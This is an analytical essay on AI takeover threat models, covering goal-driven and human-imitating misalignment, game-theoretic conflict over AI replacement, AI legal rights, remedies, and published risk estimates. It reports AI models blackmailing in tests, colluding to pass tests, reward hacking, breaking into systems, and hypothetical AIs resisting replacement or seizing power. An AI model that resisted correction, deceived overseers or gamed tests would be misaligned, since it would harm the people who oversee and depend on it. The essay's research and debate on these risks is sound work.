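The result also holds if the second aim has a limit. Suppose it is worth 10(1 − e<sup>−*p*/1000</sup>), so that it also levels off at 10 points but needs a thousand times as many units to get there. With a million units, the agent puts about 1,006 into the first aim and 998,994 into the second. Yudkowsky is right that an AI with many aims can behave almost exactly like an AI with one.

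### When people are one of the aims

Paperclips and staples are equally useless to us, so how an AI divides its resources between them doesn't affect our survival. It would matter a great deal if the first aim were human welfare. The agent with a million units would use 4.6 of them for people, which would achieve 99% of the value it could get from human welfare. People would have less than 0.0005% of the total and might live very well.

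How well people lived would depend on how much the agent cared about their welfare. The table keeps the second aim at 0.1 points per unit and varies the maximum number of points that human welfare can be worth.

| Most that human welfare can be worth | Units spent on people | Share of that value achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1 point | 2.3 | 90% |
| 0.2 points | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.1 points or less | 0 | 0% |

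If the agent's concern for people falls from 10 points to 1, people lose fairly little. If it falls to 0.1, they get nothing, because even the first unit of resources would be worth at least as much to the agent elsewhere. Slight concern for us might therefore be enough to save us, as long as it is above the level at which we get nothing. That threshold would be higher if the land and sunlight that people need were unusually useful for the AI's other aims.

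The agent would also be pursuing its own idea of human welfare. If it took welfare to mean a few thousand contented people living in a well-kept park, it could achieve 99% of its aim while everyone else lost everything.

A firm prohibition changes the result in another way. Most people would not kill a neighbour for his house, even if they calculated that they would gain from it. Suppose 50 of the 100 units belong to people, and the agent will never take anything without consent. It then divides only its own 50, and people keep theirs even if it cares nothing for their welfare.

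This works only if the agent treats the rule as absolute. If theft instead subtracts 3 points for something like guilt, taking the 50 units still adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, so the agent takes them. A fixed penalty that prevents small thefts may fail to prevent a very large one.

Even an absolute rule leaves an AI many ways to gain power. Mowshowitz argues that an AI devoted to virtue or to following rules would also see the advantages of power and pursue it as far as its principles allowed. A rule against theft, for example, does not stop an AI from buying whatever people are willing to sell. Training might also weaken the rule, which is Byrnes's worry about search.

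Amodei's observation that models have many human-like motives is therefore reassuring only if those motives include enough concern for people, or prohibitions that a model follows even when breaking them would serve its other goals. A model with many motives but neither of these would be no safer than the paperclip machine.

### What Amodei still fears

Amodei considers misalignment a real risk and does not conclude that human-like models are safe. He denies, however, that we can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable. Models develop many strange behaviours, for many reasons. Some will be persistent and some destructive, and he thinks that is enough to make very capable systems dangerous.

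Several of his examples are recognisably human failings. An AI might decide that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals. It might become paranoid or violent, as some people do, or copy the rebellious machines in science fiction. The desire for power could itself be part of its character, since some people enjoy being a mastermind more than they care about their plots. Another example is harder to classify. An AI might conclude that it is in a video game and that it wins by eliminating all the other players.

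Amodei presents these as possibilities and gives no probability for any of them. His evidence that such things could happen includes the blackmail tests and other experiments in which Claude behaved badly. He suspects that training contains many traps that seem obvious only afterwards. He expects them to be especially common as AI goes from being weaker than people to being stronger, because it will then have many new ways to act and to hide what it is doing.

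Mowshowitz finds Amodei's view too mild. But it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks only a paperclip-style goal could be catastrophic, because Amodei rejects the usual argument that AI would develop such a goal and still thinks AI could destroy humanity.

### Rivals who are not villains

A human-like AI might be dangerous even if it had no unusual vices. In their 2025 essay, Salib and Goldstein pointed out that people are human-like and fairly well aligned with one another, yet they pose a catastrophic risk to humanity. Competition for scarce resources can lead rational people into anything from petty crime to world war.

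Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this idea as a game between people and an AI roughly as capable as they are. The law treats the AI as its developer's property. If the AI shares 40% of the developer's goals, the developer would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI has reason to resist, because the replacement would not pursue the original's goals.

Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. Each number is the value of an outcome to one side.

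| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

People do better by attacking whatever the AI does. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it leaves them alone. The AI can reason the same way, so both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by leaving each other alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

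This can happen even if neither side is cruel or has an unlimited goal. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different payoffs would produce a different game. The AI's motives could change the payoffs. An AI that was fond of people would lose something it valued by destroying them. If that loss reduced the value of a successful attack from 5,000 to less than 3,000, the AI would prefer to leave people alone as long as it trusted them to leave it alone.

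### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A treaty between people and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time.

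These bargains would make both sides richer. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so the threat of a fine might deter it from breaking the law.

Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that people could still have something to sell to a superhuman AI. They imagine an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers and that is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers. Time it spends on repairs is time it could spend finding primes, so it may still benefit from paying a person to do the repairs.

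They also cite evidence that trade encourages peace among people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is only weak evidence about AI, because neither Israelis nor Palestinians were about to become vastly more capable than the other group.

One weakness of the proposal is its reliance on trade continuing for a long time. Discounting, which means giving future gains less weight, could defeat the argument. Salib and Goldstein leave it out, saying that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. Suppose each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last. Each side can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, so an unopposed attack worth 5,000 looks better. Trade would be worth more only if the chance were below 0.06%. A busy market with stable laws might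 meet that condition, but an AI that doubted people would go on respecting its rights might not expect it to.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies theories of why wars start to conflict between people and AI. Goldstein argues that the two sides would find it difficult to strike a bargain that each trusts the other to keep, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do and an AI's power may increase suddenly.

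*AI Rights for Human Safety* uses an example to show why a sudden increase in power is dangerous. People and an AI are evenly matched, and a war between them would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each expects 40% from fighting and would prefer an even split. But suppose both know that next year the AI will have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 72% from a war, so it would accept no less, and people could keep at most 28%. People would do better to fight now for an expected 40%, even though a lasting even split would be better for both sides. The AI could promise not to use its new strength, but nobody could enforce that promise.

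Legal rights might even help an AI become that strong, by letting it earn money and buy computing power. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and that an AI able to win a conflict while losing almost nothing would have no reason to trade. They would therefore deny AIs any right to privacy, to improve themselves or to reproduce. They still expect legal rights to reduce the danger overall, largely because in their model a conflict is almost certain without such rights. The case for taking the risk is weaker if conflict is less likely than their model implies. Mowshowitz thinks that AIs as capable as Amodei imagines would effectively take over just by participating in the economy, as they came to control more and more of its resources.

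Some people also worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance one right against another, and that existing law would permit an off-switch. An off-switch would be harder to combine with the proposal in *Against Coercion* (2026) to give an AI inalienable ownership of its own parameters and the computing resources it needs to exist.

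### One character, a million copies

Mutual suspicion would be worse if the AI also had human vices, because the AI would lack many of the limits that keep those vices in check in people. Mowshowitz notes that people can be in only one place at a time, have limited strength and attention, depend on others who may let them down, and grow old and die. A developer can run a million copies of an AI model at once, and none of them will age. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating the copies as a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate.

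Running many copies of one AI model also changes how a rare flaw is distributed. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would seize power by force if they could. A city of a million people has about 1,000 of them, most of them strangers to one another, and 999,000 neighbours who might resist. Now suppose that any new AI model has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being like this, and that its developer runs a million copies. The average number of would-be tyrants is the same as in the city. But usually none of the copies is dangerous, and in one case in 1,000 all of them are, with no decent majority among them to resist.

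If companies released 20 such models with independent flaws, the chance that at least one was tyrannical would be about 2%. Amodei points out that the flaws may not be independent, because companies use similar training methods and may build on a few base models. Shared flaws would make it harder to use one company's AI to guard against another's.

Copies do not always behave alike, however, since a model may misbehave only in certain circumstances. If a flaw appears in one task out of every 10,000, and a million copies each do 100 tasks a day, it will appear 10,000 times a day. These would be separate incidents, more like ordinary crime than a coup, unless the copies coordinated. The OpenAI models that left each other notes to get through tests did something similar on a small scale.

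Great power would make some familiar vices much more dangerous. A human dictator needs soldiers, engineers and tax collectors, who might stop obeying. An AI that could do all their work itself would not need anyone's consent. A self-righteous person may only annoy others, but an AI this powerful that was sure everybody else was wrong could impose its opinions on the whole world.

Ordinary human decency might not be enough either. Salib and Goldstein observe that factory farming is legal and common, and that many shoppers will pay little to prevent animals from suffering, to argue that people are unlikely to give AIs rights that require sacrifices out of kindness. An AI with typical human attitudes to weaker creatures might treat us as we treat chickens, which is just as worrying. It might treat us better, though, because it would have learned those attitudes from text written by people, who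 nearly all think that people matter more than chickens. A developer who managed to give a model real concern for people could also copy that model a million times.

### Catastrophe without a paperclip goal

An AI that learned tyranny from human examples could meet most of the four conditions for the paperclip story. Ambitious people can pursue power for decades, and someone who wants to be safe from every rival will always find another to remove. A tyrant's goal is less likely to conflict with human survival, because tyrants usually want subjects. But an AI tyrant that never died and did not depend on human obedience could prevent people from ever governing themselves again, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived.

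An AI with human-like motives could also cause human extinction. For example, it might want to punish humanity for its treatment of animals, which would be a recognisably human kind of moral fanaticism. Such an AI would not need to want unlimited resources, and it could stop once it had succeeded.

A catastrophe might not require a lasting goal. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI that expects people to attack does best by attacking first, and this remains true when the game includes the benefits of trade. An AI playing a distrustful character, with access to powerful weapons, would only have to believe in the threat long enough to act on it.

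Bad human examples could therefore lead to an existential catastrophe even if the AI had no paperclip-style goal, but there is still little evidence that they are likely to. The villainous characters researchers have produced by training models on narrow misbehaviour have been inconsistent, and in at least one experiment easy to remove, whereas an AI tyrant would have to keep its purpose for a long time and conceal it. If Byrnes is right, training would also replace human-like motives with ruthless ones before AI became powerful enough to take over. Human vices would be most dangerous in an AI that was powerful enough to seize control and still human-like enough to want control for its own sake.

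## What each threat calls for, and how to divide effort

The heater company would have to correct its chat logs to fix the sales assistant and its score to fix the complaints assistant, but some measures would help with both. The company could have someone check a sample of each assistant's work, or require a clerk's approval before either assistant acts. The more such measures can achieve, the less a developer has to choose between the two threats.

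### Which remedies serve which threat

| Remedy | Against bad human examples | Against a wrong goal | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and adding training text | Changes which characters a model learns and how it expects an AI to behave | Gives later training a better starting point, which rewards can outweigh | Mainly bad examples |
| Character training | Strengthens a decent character over the others the model can play | Helps if it covers the situations in which cheating pays | Both, but bad examples more |
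| Reward design | Stops a faulty score from bringing out a villain the model already knows | Removes the gain from cheating | Mainly wrong goals |
| Interpretability, or examining what happens inside a model | Looks for patterns that match familiar vices | Has to find a goal that nobody has described | Both, but bad examples more |
| Oversight of the model's work | Catches harmful acts that people can recognise | Catches the same acts, unless the model hides them well | Both |
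| Limits on deployment | Reduce the damage a cruel model can do | Reduce the damage a single-minded model can do | Both |

Training text, character training and reward design work best when developers know why a model misbehaves. Oversight and limits on deployment don't require that knowledge. For example, an AI that cannot send an email without a person's approval cannot blackmail anyone by email, whether it learned to blackmail from stories, people or rewards.

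Dung argues that misalignment does not depend on one design or training method, since it appears both in language models that confidently state falsehoods and in game-playing agents that exploit the score. A developer who worked only on training text would therefore miss some cases. Better text could not have kept OpenAI's motorboat on course, for example, because the agent steering it was not trained on text.

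Interpretability is better suited to detecting familiar vices, because researchers have plenty of examples of human deceit and none of an alien goal. But if Bostrom is right that very different goals lead to the same means, researchers could look for the means instead. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would probably still need some way to represent deception if it had to deceive people to make them.

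Oversight works only while people can understand what they are checking. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if every engineer in the world were working against him, he could not tell whether someone had sabotaged his phone. Greenblatt thinks fairly ordinary work might still be enough if companies fixed each problem properly and let outsiders verify the result. He expects this to be slow and expensive, and thinks it might need some government intervention. He says companies currently reveal too little for outsiders to know whether they are fixing reward hacking or only suppressing the cases they have found.

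Some measures also reduce risks that have nothing to do with misalignment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, so a measure such as filtering its outputs can reduce all three risks. They also explain that companies may do too little because a developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to others.

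### Why cleaning the data is not enough

Filtering out bad examples, which looks like the simplest way to stop a model from copying them, removes only those the filter recognises. A filter would not have flagged the number sequences in the owl experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025 as "subliminal learning". Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

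Greenblatt thinks new models inherit traits from the older models whose output they train on, which would explain why each company's models keep a recognisable character.

Developers can check where their data came from as well as what it contains. If an older model often cheated, its answers are suspect even when they look honest. Developers can also train a small model on the data to see how its behaviour changes. But that trial could miss a problem, because the owl effect was strongest between models built from the same base model, and a small trial model would usually have a different one.

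Heavy filtering also removes useful knowledge. A model that had never read about fraud would be little help to a customer who was about to be defrauded. And no filter on text can remove what a model later learns from reward.

### Whether to write less about AI takeover

If text about AI shapes how AI behaves, people who write about AI takeover may be helping to cause it. Some of them worry about this, with some support from the experiments.

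A single writer has very little influence, however. A 5,000-word essay is about 7,000 tokens, or one part in 80 million of the text that trained each model in *Alignment Pretraining*. The researchers added bad examples equal in length to nearly 800,000 such essays, but when these were spread throughout training, the models made bad choices only slightly more often. Bad examples did more harm late in training, but developers, not writers, choose the text used at that stage.

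Adding good examples also worked much better than removing most text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Most of the benefit came from the last tenth of training, so a developer could train a base model it already has on good examples. On seven common tests of ability, the added text lowered the average score by at most 4 percentage points.

The good examples depended on writing about AI takeover. The researchers had Claude draw up test situations from blog posts, interviews and textbook chapters on AI safety. For many of these situations, they had other models write documents in which an AI behaved well. The question about an AI designing its successor came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI has to make the next AI loyal to itself. Without such writing, the researchers would have had to guess which situations to cover.

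Silence would also leave voters and lawmakers unprepared for a danger nobody had told them about. Greenblatt raises a related worry. If future AIs warn their developers that the situation is dangerous, the developers might blame the warnings on too much gloomy training material and train them away. The AIs would then give optimistic advice whatever the evidence showed.

The evidence that good examples help still comes mainly from small models, and OpenAI's larger experiment found weaker effects. The evidence that bad examples do harm comes from the same experiments and is even weaker, so these results don't give people a reason to stop writing about AI takeover. A developer who is still worried can leave essays about takeover out of its training data without stopping people from reading them.

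### Dividing five units of work

As a made-up example, suppose threat A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and threat B has a 3% chance. Suppose also that the two catastrophes would be equally bad, and that each unit of work on a threat (say, a hundred researchers working for a year) removes 30% of the remaining chance that it causes one.

| Unit of work on the threat | Percentage points removed from A | Percentage points removed from B |
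|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Second | 2.10 | 0.63 |
| Third | 1.47 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Fifth | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Someone with five units of effort should put each one where it reduces risk the most. The first four go to A. The fifth goes to B, where it removes 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.72 if it went to A. The four units reduce A's chance to 2.4%, so B should get nothing only if its own chance started below that. In this example, leaving B out is justified only if A starts out more than four times as likely as B.

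The best split leaves a combined chance of 4.50%, compared with 4.68% if all five units go to A. The difference is only 0.18 percentage points, but 0.18% of eight billion lives is about 14 million.

Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to divide effort in proportion to expected harm. That would give A about 3.8 units and B about 1.2, nearly the same as the other rule. The two rules give different answers when one threat is harder to reduce. If nothing could make B less likely, the proportional rule would still assign it 1.2 units.

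A difference in the size of the losses can shift the best split toward either threat. If B's catastrophe were three times as bad as A's, the best split would be three units for A and two for B. If A's were twice as bad as B's, all five units should go to A, and B would get its first unit only if there were at least seven to divide.

The choice is less stark when some work reduces both threats. Suppose a unit of work on oversight removes 20% of the remaining chance of each. At first this is worse than working on A alone, because 20% of the combined 13 points is 2.6, while 30% of A's 10 points is 3. Oversight becomes the better choice after two units on A, so the best plan is two units on A and three on oversight. This reduces the combined chance to about 4.0%. The chance of B falls to 1.5% even though nobody works on it specifically, which is lower than the 2.1% it reached when one unit of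 work went to B. People who never work specifically on B may therefore be using their time well, even if they are wrong to think B negligible.

The example favours splitting because the first unit of work on a threat does the most good. But some remedies may do nothing until they are finished. If one of these took all five units to finish, splitting the units would waste any spent on it.

### What the published estimates cover

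Most real estimates do not separate the two threats, so they cannot simply replace the invented ones. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%". He had just described a takeover by models that seek high scores, but the figure covers every takeover scenario. He thinks the actual cause would quite likely be some quirk that he and Patel had not discussed.

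In September 2026 Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon improve itself.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives similar figures from other well-known people, including 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It points out that "doom" covers several paths to catastrophe, including people using AI as a weapon, and that inside an AI company 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", which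 sounds more like a rough impression than a calculation.

Surveys collect many such impressions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, showing them each other's reasons between rounds so they could revise their answers. The most recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from May and June 2026.

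| Whose estimate | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2026 | About 35–40% | AI takeover | 2040 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| AI experts, mid-2026 (median) | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 (average) | About 17%, or 9% with cost-effective precautions | Misaligned AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 |
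| AI researchers, October 2023 (median) | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date for most respondents |

The figures differ partly because they describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Saeri's panel gave misalignment a much higher chance of causing a catastrophe over the same period, but it counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and a computer failure could cost that much without threatening anyone's survival. The panel also gave all 24 of its risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, so some members' estimates may have been somewhat too high.

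Saeri's survey is unusual in scoring misalignment separately, but it does not separate misalignment by cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the category to cover any AI that acts against human goals or ethical standards, which includes both the imitation tyrant and the paperclip maximiser. Misaligned AI also appears under "dangerous capabilities", so the 17% may leave some of it out.

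In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power, and 47% of them put it above 10%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and 51% of them put it above 10%. The second group's estimates should have been lower, because losing control is only one way for it to happen. The wording may have caused the gap, or it could be chance, since different people answered each question. Either way, the answers are much too rough to tell a 10% threat from an 8% one.

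To divide effort, a planner needs to know how much a given piece of work would reduce the chance of catastrophe, rather than the total chance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the "probability of doom" misleading because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. Saeri's survey comes closest to measuring that reduction. Its experts thought that cost-effective precautions would remove nearly half the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, although they had to imagine what those precautions would be.

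Hubinger's earlier figures are a rare attempt to estimate a separate probability for each route. The midpoints of the ranges are 3% for pretraining alone, 12.5% for reinforcement learning that selects a bad persona, and 22.5% for reinforcement learning on long tasks. If each unit of work again removes 30% of the remaining probability, the best way to divide five units is three for long tasks, two for personas and none for pretraining alone. Human examples would still get some attention, because they supply the personas. But the two larger figures date from the start of 2024.

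### People who would put neither threat first

An AI that did exactly what it was told could still be catastrophic if someone used it to do harm. Nielsen worries that there may be an easy recipe for ending humanity that people have not been clever enough to find, and that a superintelligence could give it to anyone who asked. Developers can train a model to refuse, but other people can remove that training or build their own model without it. Nielsen sees the long-term problem as people having too much power.

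Nielsen also argues that practical work on alignment speeds up the development of dangerous AI. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, few people would have wanted to use it or invest in it. Likewise, nobody would build nuclear bombs that went off at random. He does not oppose the work but says he is torn, since people may also need it to build safe systems. If he is right, some of the units in the example would remove less risk than they seem to, and limits on deployment would look better than remedies that make a product more attractive.

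Saeri's experts gave some support to putting misuse first. They put the chance of catastrophe without new precautions at 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment. The estimate for weapons has a margin of about 6 points either way, so the order is uncertain. More experts (27%) named weapons and cyberattacks among the three risks that concerned them most than named any other risk.

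Dung gives a reason for treating misalignment differently from misuse and accidents. Misuse needs people to take part, and accidents are usually limited in time and place, but a misaligned AI more powerful than humanity might work against us permanently. This suggests that misalignment would cause a greater loss, but not that it is more likely.

Other people would start with harms AI already causes, such as fraud, discrimination and invasion of privacy. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about worsening inequality. Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by extreme concern, and a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. They point out that people may call something concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and that they cannot tell from the survey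 which reason people had. The answers also predate the AI agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026.

People can measure present harms and see whether a remedy works. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, including crime that didn't involve AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the figure to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Work on these harms can overlap with work on the two threats. For example, the sales assistant that lies about stock is already cheating customers, and it lies because it copied bad human examples.

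In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a view that underlies both threats. They compare AI instead to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously. They offer their view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

Their prediction depends on how long technologies take to spread. According to a review in Jotwell, they distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. They argue that most advances in generative AI have been inventions, and that wide diffusion is still distant. If so, people should have time to find faults and set rules before they depend on AI for anything vital.

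*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that would not make the essay wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better objection, because the OpenAI model responsible did harm during a test, without any law firm or power station having adopted it. Greenblatt's route to takeover, in which AIs shape the next model's values, would not need wide adoption either, because it could begin inside one company.

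Narayanan and Kapoor have since renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and are expanding the essay into a book planned for 2027. In February 2026, they and other researchers proposed that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that gets a task right nine times in ten may be good enough to draft letters but unfit to control a power grid, even if it has no bad motives.

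Many forecasters share that concern. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.
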